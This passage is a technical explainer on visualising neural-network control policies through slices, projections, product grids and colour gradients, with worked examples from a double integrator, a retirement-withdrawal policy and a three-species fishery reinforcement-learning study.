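# Interpreting a neural network control policy by plotting it over chosen state variables

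## How a policy with many inputs becomes a picture

A control policy is a rule that gives an action for each condition a system can be in. A simple thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn on the heat below 19 degrees. In many newer controllers, a neural network takes in a list of numbers that describe the system and uses layers of arithmetic to compute an action, such as a steering angle or a fishing quota. An automatic training process sets the network's weights, which are the multipliers in that arithmetic, but reading them gives almost no idea of what the controller will do. So people plot the action against a few of the inputs and look at the shape.

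A plot can show the whole policy when the network has only one or two inputs. When there are more, the person drawing the plot has to choose how to handle the inputs that aren't on its axes. Several choices are reasonable, and they give different pictures of the same network.

### States, actions and training

The numbers that describe a system at a given moment are its state variables, and one full set of their values is a state. Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, simulated a fishery whose state is three stock sizes, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The state space is the set of all combinations of values that the state variables can take, here a cube. In the hardest version of the problem the fleet catches two of the species, so an action is a pair of numbers: the fraction of $X$ and the fraction of $Y$ to catch this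 year. The policy is the function that leads from state to action,

$$\pi(X, Y, Z) = (M_X, M_Y).$$

An episode is one simulated run of the controlled system. In this fishery, an episode begins at a fixed state and lasts 200 simulated years, but ends early if any stock drops to 0.05, which counts as a near-extinction.

Reinforcement learning finds the weights by trial and error, without anyone supplying the right action for any state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop in which a program observes the state and acts, and the simulation returns a new state and a numerical reward. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that behaviour which earned a high total reward becomes more likely. The loop repeats for thousands to millions of steps. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t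 r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the three-species fishery, the reward is the year's catch, with a penalty of $100/t$ for a near-extinction in year $t$, so an early collapse is penalised most.

Training corrects the network using the states that the simulated runs reach. This matters for plotting because the network returns an action for any input, including combinations of stocks that never occur, where training has not directly corrected its output.

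### Why people plot the function, and why they can't plot all of it

The fishery network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but it still has between four and five thousand weights. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues find the weights hard to interpret and the shape of the policy function much easier. The effect of one weight depends on all the others, whereas the output has a plain meaning (the fraction of a stock to catch per year), and fisheries managers already have rules to compare it with. The classical rule is constant escapement, under which managers catch the surplus $X - E$ if the stock $X$ is above some level $E$, and otherwise catch nothing. As a fraction of the stock, the catch is $1 - E/X$ above that level and zero below it, which gives a curve that anyone in the field would recognise.

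A policy with many inputs is hard to draw because the graph of a function of $d$ variables needs $d+1$ dimensions, one for each variable and one for the value. In *HyperSlice*, van Wijk and van Liere explain that a curve can show a function of one variable, a coloured image or a mountain landscape can show two, and a semi-transparent volume can show three, but hardly anybody can form a mental image beyond four. Writing the function out as a table is also impractical. With 1,000 bins for each of three species, the table has a billion entries.

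HyperSlice draws the function over every pair of variables, holding the other variables at the coordinates of one chosen point, and arranges the panels in a matrix. For ten variables sampled at 25 values each, the matrix takes 28,125 evaluations of the function, while a full grid would take $25^{10}$, or about 95 trillion. The matrix needs far fewer because it covers only flat slices through the chosen point, so the user has to drag that point around to see the function elsewhere. Van Wijk and van Liere concede that building a complete mental picture from the panels is difficult, if not impossible.

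A small invented rule makes the choices easier to follow. Let $x$ be the stock that the fleet catches and $z$ the stock of a second species, and let the fraction caught be

$$a(x,z) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{0.8 - 0.4z}{x}\right).$$

This is an escapement rule whose level depends on $z$. Fishing starts at $x = 0.8$ when $z = 0$ and at $x = 0.4$ when $z = 1$. Two variables would fit in one landscape plot, so the methods below aren't necessary here, but the rule is simple enough to check each of them by hand. Suppose someone wants to plot only $a$ against $x$.

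### Holding the other variables still

A slice is a plot of the action over one or two variables with all the others held at fixed values. Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, write it in a general form. Split the variables into a set $S$ to draw and a set $C$ to hold, choose a fixed value $u_C$ for the held ones, and plot

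$$f(x_S,\; x_C = u_C) \quad \text{against} \quad x_S.$$

With $z$ held at 0.5, the invented rule becomes $a(x, 0.5) = \max(0,\, 1 - 0.6/x)$. The curve is zero up to $x = 0.6$ and then rises to 0.4 at $x = 1$. It is accurate, but it doesn't show that the rule depends on $z$, so someone who saw only this curve would take the rule for ordinary constant escapement.

One precaution is to plot slices at several values of the fixed variable. Hurley and colleagues fit a surface that predicts ozone from wind speed and solar radiation, then slice it at radiation values of 250, 150 and 50. At 250 the predicted ozone depends strongly on wind speed, and this dependence weakens at each lower radiation value, which no single slice could show.

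Roboticists use slices too. *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses* (2020) presents a network that moves a robot's hand to push and lift an object. The paper plots the network's actions as arrows over two position coordinates, with the hand's pitch angle held fixed. The arrows point towards the path the task requires, which the paper takes as a sign that the policy can recover from disturbances. The plot supports this only at that pitch angle, and doesn't show how the policy responds to a disturbance that tilts the hand.

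A worse problem with many variables is that most places to slice contain no data. Hurley and colleagues took data sets of 2,000 rows and 15 numeric variables and centred slices on randomly picked rows. In two real data sets, an average slice contained 8 and 16 of the 2,000 observations. In simulated data with independent variables, it contained about one, the row it was centred on. Placing the slices at the centres of clusters raised the averages for the real data to 23 and 34. All these slices passed through places with at least one observation, whereas an arbitrary combination of settings will usually have none nearby. A plot of a policy doesn't show where data are missing, because the network produces a curve there as smoothly as anywhere else.

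### Letting the other variables vary

The alternative is to plot many state-action points on a few coordinates and leave the omitted variables free. This is a projection. If an episode passes through the states $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the projection of the visited states on variable $i$ is the set of points

$$\{(s_{t,i},\, \pi(s_t)) : t = 1, \dots, T\}.$$

*A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (Laa, Cook and Valencia, 2019) gives the general form of a projection as a matrix product, $\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{A}$. Each row of $\mathbf{X}$ is a point, and the columns of $\mathbf{A}$ are the directions to plot. If the rows are $(x, z, a)$, setting the columns of $\mathbf{A}$ to $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ drops $z$ and leaves $a$ to be plotted against $x$. A column can also combine several variables into one direction.

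Dropping a coordinate stacks points on top of one another. Laa and colleagues give the example of a solid ball and a hollow one, which are hard to tell apart in projection because points from the front and back cover the middle of both. A thin slice through the centre shows the difference immediately. Projection can also hide the shape of a border between groups. When Laa and colleagues trained a classifier on three measurements of wines, the border around one group was a sphere, but the projection hid this. With five measurements, the border looked almost straight in projection, but slices showed a bend near the centre.

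Slices and projections suit different kinds of structure. Furnas and Buja (1994) explain in *Prosection views* that projections easily display structure of low dimension, while slices (which they call sections) easily display structure of low codimension, meaning structure with only a dimension or so fewer than the whole space. A controlled system has both. The path it follows during an episode is a line, however many variables there are, and a projection draws it as one, whereas a slice would meet it at a point or miss it altogether. The border between the states where the fleet fishes and the states where it stays in port has one dimension fewer than the state space, so a slice shows it clearly but a projection blurs it.

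A compromise is to project only the visited states that lie close to a slice, but the cut-off distance has to grow with the number of variables. For data of radius 1, the default setting chosen by Laa and colleagues gives a cut-off of 0.1 in three dimensions and 0.46 in five, where the slice covers a good part of the data's width.

Visited states have the merit of being real and the drawback of being patchy, since a well-run fishery spends most of its time in a small part of the cube. Many researchers therefore make up their own test states. They choose a list of values $G_j$ for each variable and evaluate the policy on every combination,

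$$G = G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_d,$$

which is a product grid, and then project the results. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues evaluated their network on grids of this kind. One has 51 values of $X$, 5 of $Y$ and 5 of $Z$, so 1,275 states in all. The values of $X$ run all the way from 0 to 1, including stocks below 0.05, at which an episode would already have ended. For $Y$ and $Z$ they took the 5 values from a window of stock sizes that was typical in the simulated episodes, which keeps each of those two within a plausible range. It doesn't keep the combinations plausible. A high $Y$ and a low $Z$ may each be common and never occur in the same year, and the grid contains them together regardless.

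### Three correct pictures of one rule

This example uses the invented rule again, on a product grid with only two values of $z$, 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives the action at several stock sizes, with the slice at $z = 0.5$ for comparison.

| $x$ | Slice at $z = 0.5$ | Point at $z = 0.25$ | Point at $z = 0.75$ | Average of the two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
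| 0.7 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

At $x = 0.6$, the slice shows no fishing, while the projected grid shows two points, one at zero and one at 0.167. Averaging the grid over $z$ gives 0.083, the partial dependence of the action on $x$. All three results are correct because the slice shows the action at one value of $z$, the points show the actions at two others, and the average is the expected action when those two values are equally common.

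From $x = 0.7$ upwards, the average matches the slice, because 0.5 is halfway between 0.25 and 0.75. They differ at $x = 0.6$ because the rule cuts the catch off at zero. Without the cut-off, the two points there would be $-0.167$ and $+0.167$, which average to zero, as in the slice. But a fleet can't catch a negative amount of fish, so the rule replaces the first number with 0, which raises the average. Averaging a function's outputs gives the same result as feeding it the average input only where the function is straight. Policies bend where they switch from one behaviour to another, and people tend to be interested in those regions.

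Plotting the visited states can give a fourth answer. Suppose the two species rise and fall together, so that whenever $x$ is near 0.6, $z$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The points from real episodes at $x = 0.6$ then lie between 0.133 and 0.2, with none at zero. The slice at $z = 0.5$ and the grid point at $z = 0.25$ both show the policy's output accurately, but for combinations of $x$ and $z$ that don't occur in this system.

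### Colour as one more variable

In the projected grid, the two points at $x = 0.6$ look alike, so a reader can't tell why one is higher. Shading each point by its value of $z$, say from dark for low to light for high, makes the reason visible. The light points lie above the dark ones wherever $z$ makes a difference, and with more than two values of $z$ the shades form a colour gradient up the page. If $z$ had no influence, the points at each $x$ would coincide.

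In this example, the horizontal axis and colour together show every input, but in the three-species fishery they leave one out. If $X$ is on the horizontal axis and $Z$ sets the colour, each value of $X$ on the grid has 25 points above it, five of each shade. Any vertical spread within one shade comes from $Y$, the input left out.

A colour gradient shows the values of $z$ at the tested points, not the derivative of the action with respect to $z$, which has to be calculated separately. Under the invented rule, that derivative is $0.4/x$ where the fleet fishes and zero where it doesn't. At $x = 0.6$, it is 0.667 for $z$ above 0.5 and 0 for $z$ below 0.5. The coloured points show the action rising by 0.167 as $z$ increases by 0.5, which gives an average slope of 0.333, but the derivative at $x = 0.6$ never equals 0.333.

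How to read the colours also depends on where the points come from. On a product grid, every $x$ comes with the same set of shades, so any pattern in the colours must come from the policy. Among visited states, the shade may also drift from left to right because $x$ and $z$ grow together, which would happen even if the policy ignored $z$.

Colour has no standard meaning in these plots, so it helps to check the legend too. In HyperSlice, the shade of grey shows the value of the function. Hurley and colleagues use colour to show how far observations lie from the slice, fading the more distant ones towards white.

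### Where plotting stands among other explanations

Little research has been published on this approach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, on explaining what a trained agent does. Among the works that explain a whole policy, 88 make the policy itself readable or fit a readable substitute to it, 49 make the description of the environment readable, 29 summarise behaviour through selected episodes or states, and only 10 use visual analysis. Three of those 10 map the network's internal activations and do not use state variables as axes.

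The count of ten probably understates how often people plot policies. Saulières searched earlier surveys, their references, and keywords such as "explainable" and "interpretable". That search misses a fisheries paper that plots its policy in one figure of the results, and the one by Montealegre-Mora and colleagues is not among the ten. Scientists plot functions without calling it a method, which may also be why so few have studied when it goes wrong.

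The main alternative to plotting the policy is to fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and study that instead. Saulières counts 34 surrogates in a survey, half of them decision trees. A surrogate approximates the policy over the whole state space, while a plot shows the network's exact outputs over a small part of it. Some tools combine the two. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface, one of ten in the survey, that displays an agent's states, policy and expected rewards and answers questions about its choices using a decision tree fitted to the policy. The interface works only if a person can interpret the state variables, as a doctor can interpret a count of infected cells. Plots over state variables have the same requirement, so when the input is the pixels of a video game, the axes must be something other than the raw inputs.

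## Two policies small enough to plot whole

When a system has only two state variables, a map with one on each axis and the action as colour shows the whole policy, so there is no need to choose between slices, projections and averages. For a one-species fishery, a single curve shows the whole policy. The two problems below can also be solved without a neural network, so readers can compare the network's map with a reference solution.

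### A mass that must stop at the origin

A mass slides along a line without friction. Its position is $x$, its velocity is $v$, and the controller pushes it with a force $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. If the mass is 1, the force equals the acceleration:

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = u.$$

Control theorists call this system the double integrator, because summing the force over time gives the velocity and summing the velocity gives the position. The task is to bring the mass to rest at $x = 0$ as quickly as possible.

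The fastest policy always pushes at full force. The reason comes from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a standard tool of optimal control that Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets out. At every moment the best force minimises a quantity called the Hamiltonian, which for this problem is

$$H = 1 + \lambda_x v + \lambda_v u.$$

Here $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_v$ measure how much a small increase in position or velocity would add to the remaining time. The force appears only in the last term, so $H$ is smallest at $u = -1$ when $\lambda_v$ is positive and at $u = 1$ when it is negative. The principle also requires that $\dot{\lambda}_x = 0$ and $\dot{\lambda}_v = -\lambda_x$, so $\lambda_v$ is linear in time and can cross zero at most once. The best control therefore applies full force in one direction and switches at most once to full force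 in the other, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control.

What remains is to find where to switch. Suppose the mass is moving right at speed $v$ and brakes at full force. It stops after a time $v$, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers a distance of $v^2/2$. To stop exactly at the target, it must start braking at $x = -v^2/2$. Motion to the left is the mirror image, and one formula covers both:

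$$x = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, v\,|v|.$$

This is the switching curve, two half-parabolas that join at the origin in an S shape. The best force is $1$ to the left of the curve and $-1$ to the right. A mass that starts from rest at $x = -4$ accelerates for 2 units of time, reaches the curve at $x = -2$ with speed 2, and brakes for another 2 units.

The switching curve depends on the system's dynamics. *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* (2026) explains that with friction proportional to speed, the control still switches at most once, but the curve is logarithmic instead of parabolic. Comparing a network with the wrong curve would make a good policy look faulty.

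### Learned maps close to the origin

A network can learn this rule well over a small region. In *Time-optimal neural feedback control of nilpotent systems as a binary classification problem*, Bicego, Gue and colleagues (2025) computed exact solutions from 50 starting states, with position and velocity both between $-1$ and $1$, and recorded 100 points along each path. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to output the probability that the right force is $1$. It picked the correct force for 99.38% of the points held back for testing.

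Their map of the result shows strong colour on either side of the switching curve and a pale band of low confidence along it. Errors in that band could matter a lot, because every optimal path meets the curve and follows it to the origin. Bicego and colleagues therefore tried calling the exact solver whenever the network's confidence fell below a cut-off. On a test path, they called the solver at 1% of the points and it made little difference to the time taken, so the network was mostly right even where its confidence was low.

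A map of agreement with the known solution can show much more serious trouble. *Error whitening* (2026) compared training algorithms on the double integrator, using networks that estimate the value of each action. With the Gauss-Newton method, the learned action matched the known one nearly everywhere except in a narrow region along the curve. With Adam, a widely used algorithm, the network agreed with the known solution on one side of the curve and disagreed on the other, as it would if it preferred the same action everywhere. Networks trained with Adam never solved the task. The size of the errors in the estimated values is a poor guide to this kind of failure, because even large errors don't change the chosen action if the better action still has the higher estimated value.

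### Why the boundary straightens farther out

*Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) investigates why networks that control the double integrator perform worse when the mass starts farther away than it did in training. The explanation depends on the function inside each neuron. Most of the networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at $-1$ and $1$, and have no constant terms. A neuron in the first layer multiplies position and velocity each by its own weight, adds the results and applies tanh.

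Write the state as $s = l\,d$, where $l$ is its distance from the origin of the map and $d$ is its direction. If $w_i$ is the pair of weights for neuron $i$, the neuron's output is

$$\tanh(l\, w_i \cdot d) \;\to\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_i \cdot d > 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } w_i \cdot d < 0, \end{cases} \qquad \text{as } l \to \infty.$$

Far from the origin, then, the first layer's outputs are all close to 1 or −1, and their signs depend on the state's direction from the origin but not its distance. Since the later layers receive only these outputs, the force depends only on the ratio of position to velocity, and any boundary between pushing left and pushing right must be a straight ray from the origin. The switching curve isn't a ray, because the ratio $x/v$ along it equals $-|v|/2$, which changes with speed. Close to the origin, where tanh hasn't flattened, the learned boundary can bend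 to follow the curve.

Each first-layer neuron contributes one possible boundary, the line where its weighted sum is zero, but most of these lines have no visible effect. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a hand-built network with two first-layer neurons, whose output is a force between $-5$ and $5$. Crossing one neuron's line flips the force from nearly full in one direction to nearly full in the other, while crossing the second neuron's line changes the force by only 0.07.

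With so few inputs, even the weights can be interpreted. In one trained network, the most influential neuron had weights of 0.38 on position and 0.31 on velocity, so their weighted sum is zero along the line $x = -0.82v$. The boundary on the map ran parallel to that line, 1.26 units away. This shift is possible because a network's output changes continuously, so each line is the middle of a strip in which the force passes from one value to the other.

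Zhang and colleagues trained networks with four common reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). With all four, the boundary was curved near the origin and close to straight across the wider map. They also tried networks that have constant terms and use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Those maps had straight boundaries too. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so any boundary that runs off to infinity must end up straight. The paper attributes the straight boundaries to flattening, but that can't explain the ReLU maps, since ReLU has no upper limit.

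### What a straight boundary costs

Suppose the limit on the force is 1 again and a network has learned the boundary $x = -v$. This line crosses the switching curve at speed 2, where braking starts 2 units from the target under either boundary. At speed 4, braking starts 4 units from the target under the learned boundary, but stopping takes $4^2/2 = 8$ units.

A mass that starts from rest at $x = -12$ reaches the line in exactly that state. It passes the target at a speed of 2.8, stops 4 units beyond it, then returns and settles after a total of 12 time units. The optimal policy switches at $x = -6$ and takes 6.9 time units.

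At low speeds, switching the force at the same line brakes the mass too early. Starting from rest at $x = -1.5$, the mass reaches the line at $x = -1$ with speed 1, but it could have kept accelerating until $x = -0.75$. The force then flips back and forth and holds the mass on the line, where its distance from the target shrinks by a factor of $e$ in each unit of time. The mass takes 3.3 units of time in total to come within 0.1 of the target, while the optimal policy would have stopped it at the target after 2.45.

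The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show both faults. They allowed a force of up to 5, so their switching curve is $x = -v|v|/10$, and they released the mass from rest at three distances. The correct braking points follow from the curve:

| Starting position | Braking should start at | Speed there | Speed divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-10$ | $-5$ | 7.1 | 1.41 |
| $-20$ | $-10$ | 10.0 | 1.00 |
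| $-40$ | $-20$ | 14.1 | 0.71 |

A straight boundary through the origin has a single ratio of speed to distance, so it can suit only one of these starts. A network whose boundary suited the start at $-10$ overshot from $-20$ and $-40$. Another, whose boundary suited $-40$, moved slowly towards the target from $-10$ and $-20$.

One network failed altogether. Its map had several boundaries fanning out from the origin, with a wedge between them where position, velocity and force all had the same sign. A mass in that wedge is on one side of the target, moving away from it, and being pushed farther away. The mass never leaves the wedge because the wedge widens with distance from the origin.

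Zhang and colleagues call the overshoot unavoidable. That is true of a fixed network as the starting distance grows without limit, but too strong for any bounded range, where training on more distant starts can bend the boundary farther out. A designer who knew the physics could also replace the input $v$ with $v|v|$, which turns the switching curve into a straight line. The networks were trained to maximise a discounted reward, not speed of arrival, so a policy that departs from the time-optimal curve may be the right one for that goal. The argument about straight boundaries holds for any reward, but it doesn't show how much of the lost time in a particular run comes from the reward instead.

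### Spending a pension over thirty years

*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (Chen and Dang, 2026) considers a 65-year-old Australian who retires with a million dollars and plans for 30 years. Each year the policy sets a withdrawal, normally between 35,000 and 60,000 dollars after inflation, and then splits the remaining money between stocks and a risk-free asset. The objective is to maximise the expected total withdrawals plus the average final wealth in the worst 5% of outcomes. The state consists of time and wealth, so two heat maps, one for the withdrawal and one for the stock share, show the complete policy.

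A program computes the reference solution backwards from the last year. At each of many wealth levels, it searches for the best withdrawal and stock share, given what it has already found for later years. Chen and Dang ran this on three successively finer grids and got values of 1,600.08, 1,604.19 and 1,605.22, in thousands of dollars. The last refinement changed the value by only 0.06%, so they took 1,605.22 as the reference.

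Their networks have only two hidden layers of five neurons each. They trained the policies on 256,000 simulated market histories and tested them on 2.56 million new ones. The average value over 100 training runs was 1,600.76 when every run used the same training histories, and 1,606.06 when each run drew a fresh set. The higher figure is slightly above the reference. No policy can beat a true optimum, but the reference is an approximation, and small errors in the grid or a slightly favourable set of test histories could explain a gap that small.

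Chen and Dang compare one trained network's heat maps with those of the reference. The stock shares match closely, including at the wealth levels that simulated retirees typically reach. The withdrawal map has almost only two colours, because the retiree withdraws close to the minimum below a wealth boundary that moves over time and close to the maximum above it. The network puts this boundary in nearly the right place but blurs it into a thin band. In a slice at year 15, the withdrawal curve has a steep step in the reference and a slightly rounded one in the network.

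The blur comes from the way the network produces a withdrawal. For a retiree with at least 60,000 dollars, the formula in thousands of dollars is

$$q = 35 + \frac{25}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is a smooth function of time and wealth that the network computes. For the withdrawal to rise from 36 to 59, $z$ has to climb from about $-3.2$ to $3.2$. If $z$ rises by 0.1 for every extra thousand dollars of wealth, the change takes about 64,000 dollars. A sharper step needs a steeper $z$, which usually means larger weights, and the training procedure includes a small penalty on large weights.

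More training can narrow the band but can't remove the largest error. If the true rule jumps from 35 to 60, a continuous curve has to pass through 47.5 near the jump, which is 12.5 away from both values. The largest difference between two heat maps is therefore a poor measure of how well they agree. A better measure would be the share of visited states in which the two withdrawals differ by more than, say, a thousand dollars. Chen and Dang don't report this share and describe the agreement between the maps only in words.

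Wrong choices in the band also cost the retiree very little, because taking more money now and leaving it invested are about equally good close to the boundary. Training therefore has little to correct there. Chen and Dang's convergence proof allows jumps in the best policy, provided that wealth has zero probability of landing exactly on one when a decision is due. They consider this plausible because market returns vary continuously. In the double integrator, however, the optimal path stays on the switching curve throughout the braking phase, so every run would pass through an equally thin band of errors there.

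### How far the axes should reach

A score can show that a policy is slow, but not why. A straight boundary can make the mass overshoot or creep, and both lose time. On the map, the boundary lies on one side of the switching curve when the mass overshoots and on the other when it creeps. The map also shows any wedge of states where the policy applies the wrong force, even if no test run entered it.

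The range of the axes determines whether these faults are visible. The map by Bicego and colleagues covers positions and velocities from $-0.25$ to $0.25$, a sixteenth of the area from which they drew their starting states. It shows how the network handles the curve near the target, but a boundary that straightens farther out would fall outside the map.

A map limited to the training range might reveal little about a policy, as another version of the task shows. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), episodes start with a position between $-1$ and $1$ and a velocity between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and end once both are within 0.1 of zero. From those starts, an optimal run never goes much above speed 1. If a network learned the boundary $x = -v/2$, that line would stay within 0.125 of the switching curve up to speed 1, hardly more than the tolerance for finishing. On a map of that range,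 it would look like a slightly straighter version of the correct curve. At speed 4, however, the network would start braking 2 units from the target instead of 8.

Extending the axes is useful only as far as the system might go, for example after a harder knock or a more distant start. The optimal policy's top speed is a rough guide. From rest at a distance $D$, it is $\sqrt{D}$, or about 3.5 for a start 12 units away. The policy with the boundary $x = -v$ reached 4 from the same place because it braked late, so axes that stopped at the optimal top speed would have left out the state in which it went wrong.

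## A three-species fishery: colour gradients and correlations

With a single fish stock, anyone who knows the best rule can plot it alongside the policy's curve. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues did this for a stock whose best rule leaves half the maximum population in the water. Their network correctly stopped fishing at low stocks. At higher stocks it set quotas slightly too low, most noticeably at the largest sizes, which the simulations rarely reached. Over 100 test runs the network earned as much as the best rule, so nobody would have found the difference from the score.

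They also trained a network to protect an ecosystem near a tipping point, a problem for which they knew of no best rule. The network's policy curve had kinks, which they took as a sign that more training could improve it. Three of the four authors then worked on the 2023 fishery study, where three species interact. That problem also has no known best rule, and its policy can't be drawn as a single curve, so Montealegre-Mora and colleagues projected the policy onto what they call "certain relevant axes".

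### The fishery

Species $X$ and $Y$ compete with each other, and species $Z$ eats both. The fleet catches $X$ and $Y$ but never $Z$. Each year it takes its catch first, and then the stocks change by

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta X &= r_X X(1-X) - \frac{0.3\,Z X^2}{0.09+X^2} - 0.1\,XY,\\
\Delta Y &= Y(1-Y) - \frac{0.33\,Z Y^2}{0.09+Y^2} - 0.1\,XY,\\
\Delta Z &= 0.1\,(X + 1.1\,Y - 1)\,Z,
\end{aligned}$$

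plus a random shock to each. In the first two lines, the first term is growth that slows as the stock approaches 1, the second is what the predator eats, and the third is the loss to competition. The growth rate $r_X$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the first hundred years and then stays there, as a crude stand-in for climate change. The paper gives the variance of the shocks as 0.05, which would make a typical shock about 0.22. Shocks that large would wipe out the predator within a few decades in most runs, so 0.05 is more likely the standard deviation.

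By the last equation, the predator increases only if $X + 1.1Y$ is above 1 after the fleet has taken its catch. If the fleet leaves 0.5 of each prey species, the sum is 1.05 and the predator grows by 0.5% a year. If it leaves 0.4 of each, the sum is 0.84 and the predator shrinks by 1.6% a year. The fleet can therefore starve the predator without ever catching it. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (2019) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that a fishing threshold above zero doesn't affect whether a lone species persists but does matter once two species interact.

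The network receives only the three stock sizes, not the year or the growth rate, so the same stocks lead to the same catch in year 10 and year 150, even though $X$ grows only half as fast by then. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained it with the PPO algorithm at its default settings, which took half an hour to an hour.

### The two classical rules

Constant escapement leaves a fixed amount $E$ of fish in the water, so when the stock $X$ is above $E$, the fraction caught is $1 - E/X$. Constant mortality catches a fixed fraction $a$ of the stock each year, so the yearly catch is $aX$, and a plot of the fraction caught against the stock is a horizontal line.

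For a single stock with growth $rX(1-X/K)$, where $K$ is the largest population the habitat can support, the best escapement is $K/2$, because the stock grows fastest there. Under constant mortality, the stock settles where growth equals catch, at $X = K(1-a/r)$. The yearly catch is then $aK(1-a/r)$, which reaches its maximum of $rK/4$ at $a = r/2$. (The paper's text box mistakenly gives this maximum catch as the best mortality rate.) At their best settings, both rules produce the same long-run catch if conditions stay constant. A practical drawback of constant escapement is that it closes the fishery in any year when the stock is below $E$, and managers seldom use it outside salmon fisheries.

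To make the comparison fair, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tuned both rules on the three-species simulation instead of using these formulas. They tried 2,601 pairs of escapement levels and 2,601 pairs of mortality rates, ran 100 episodes with each pair, and kept the best pair for each rule. For escapement, a ridge of pairs did about equally well, and each time they repeated the tuning they got a different pair on that ridge.

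### How the figure is built

The figure shows the fractions caught, $M_X$ and $M_Y$, for every combination of a set of stock values. One of the fished stocks runs from 0 to 1, and the other two stocks each take several values within their typical ranges. Each panel plots one fraction against that fished stock and colours each point by one of the other two stocks.

The caption of the appendix version of the figure, which shows the network before smoothing, gives 100 values for the sweep, while the method description gives 51. This difference has little effect on the plotted shape.

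The windows matter more because they come from the policy's own episodes, so they cover the states that the policy usually keeps the fishery in. If it usually keeps the predator healthy, very low values of $Z$ fall outside the window and off the colour scale. The figure can show how the policy adjusts to ordinary changes in $Z$ but not what it does when $Z$ is close to collapse, which is when a manager would most want to know. The swept stock has the opposite problem, because the left edge of a panel shows the catch for an almost extinct $X$ alongside typical amounts of $Y$ and $Z$.

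The figure also shows the tuned constant-escapement rule for comparison. Because of the ridge, tuning the rule again would have moved this reference curve with no loss of reward. The distance between the policy and the curve therefore means little, and only the difference in shape is informative.

### What the colour gradient can establish

The published panels of $M_X$ against $X$ and $M_Y$ against $Y$ colour each point by $Z$. Under constant escapement, $M_X$ would depend only on $X$ and $M_Y$ only on $Y$, so the points in each panel would lie on one curve regardless of colour. Instead, they separate by colour in both panels. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues conclude that the policy resembles constant escapement, except that the escapement level of each fished species changes with the other stocks. The fleet fishes harder when there are more predators.

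The separation of colours shows that the catch depends on $Z$, but doesn't by itself show that the threshold moves. For example, two invented rules could agree when $Z$ is high, both using an escapement level of 0.4. When $Z$ is low, the first rule raises the level to 0.6, while the second keeps it at 0.4 and halves the fraction caught.

| $X$ | Low $Z$, threshold moves to 0.6 | Low $Z$, catch halved | High $Z$, either rule |
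|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.600 |

Both rules produce a colour gradient with the high-$Z$ curves on top, and they are identical at $X = 0.8$. They differ at the bottom of the panel, where the curves rise from zero at different stock sizes under the first rule but at the same stock size under the second. As a result, when $X$ is 0.5 and predators are scarce, one rule closes the fishery and the other allows light fishing.

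The amount left in the water distinguishes the two rules. Wherever the policy fishes, this amount is $X(1 - M_X)$, the escapement level implied by a point. For the moving threshold at low $Z$, it is 0.6 at both $X = 0.8$ and $X = 1$, while for the halved catch it rises from 0.45 at $X = 0.5$ to 0.7 at $X = 1$. If the authors' reading is right, the amount left should stay constant along $X$ for each fixed pair of $Y$ and $Z$. They don't report this calculation, and their wording is inconsistent about which rule the policy follows. The abstract describes escapement values that depend on the other species, but the discussion of a sample episode describes scaling the fishing effort with $Z$, which sounds more like the halved catch.

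### The anti-correlation between $X$ and the catch of $Y$

A third panel plots $M_Y$, the fraction of $Y$ caught, against $X$, the stock of the other species. Under constant escapement, $M_Y$ depends only on $Y$, so it should not correlate with $X$. But $M_Y$ tends to fall as $X$ rises, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues take this as further evidence that each threshold depends on the other species.

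In a plot of visited states that would be weak evidence. Suppose that a rule keeps $Y$ at an escapement level of 0.5 and ignores $X$ completely, and that the fishery passes through three states in which one competitor is up when the other is down:

| $X$ | $Y$ | $M_Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The fraction of $Y$ caught falls steadily as $X$ rises, although the rule never uses $X$.

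A product grid rules this out. In this example each $X$ would get all three values of $M_Y$, and the average would be 0.181 everywhere. More generally, if $M_Y$ doesn't depend on $X$, then for each pair $(y_j, z_k)$ on the grid

$$\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})\, M_Y(y_j, z_k) = M_Y(y_j, z_k) \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}) = 0,$$

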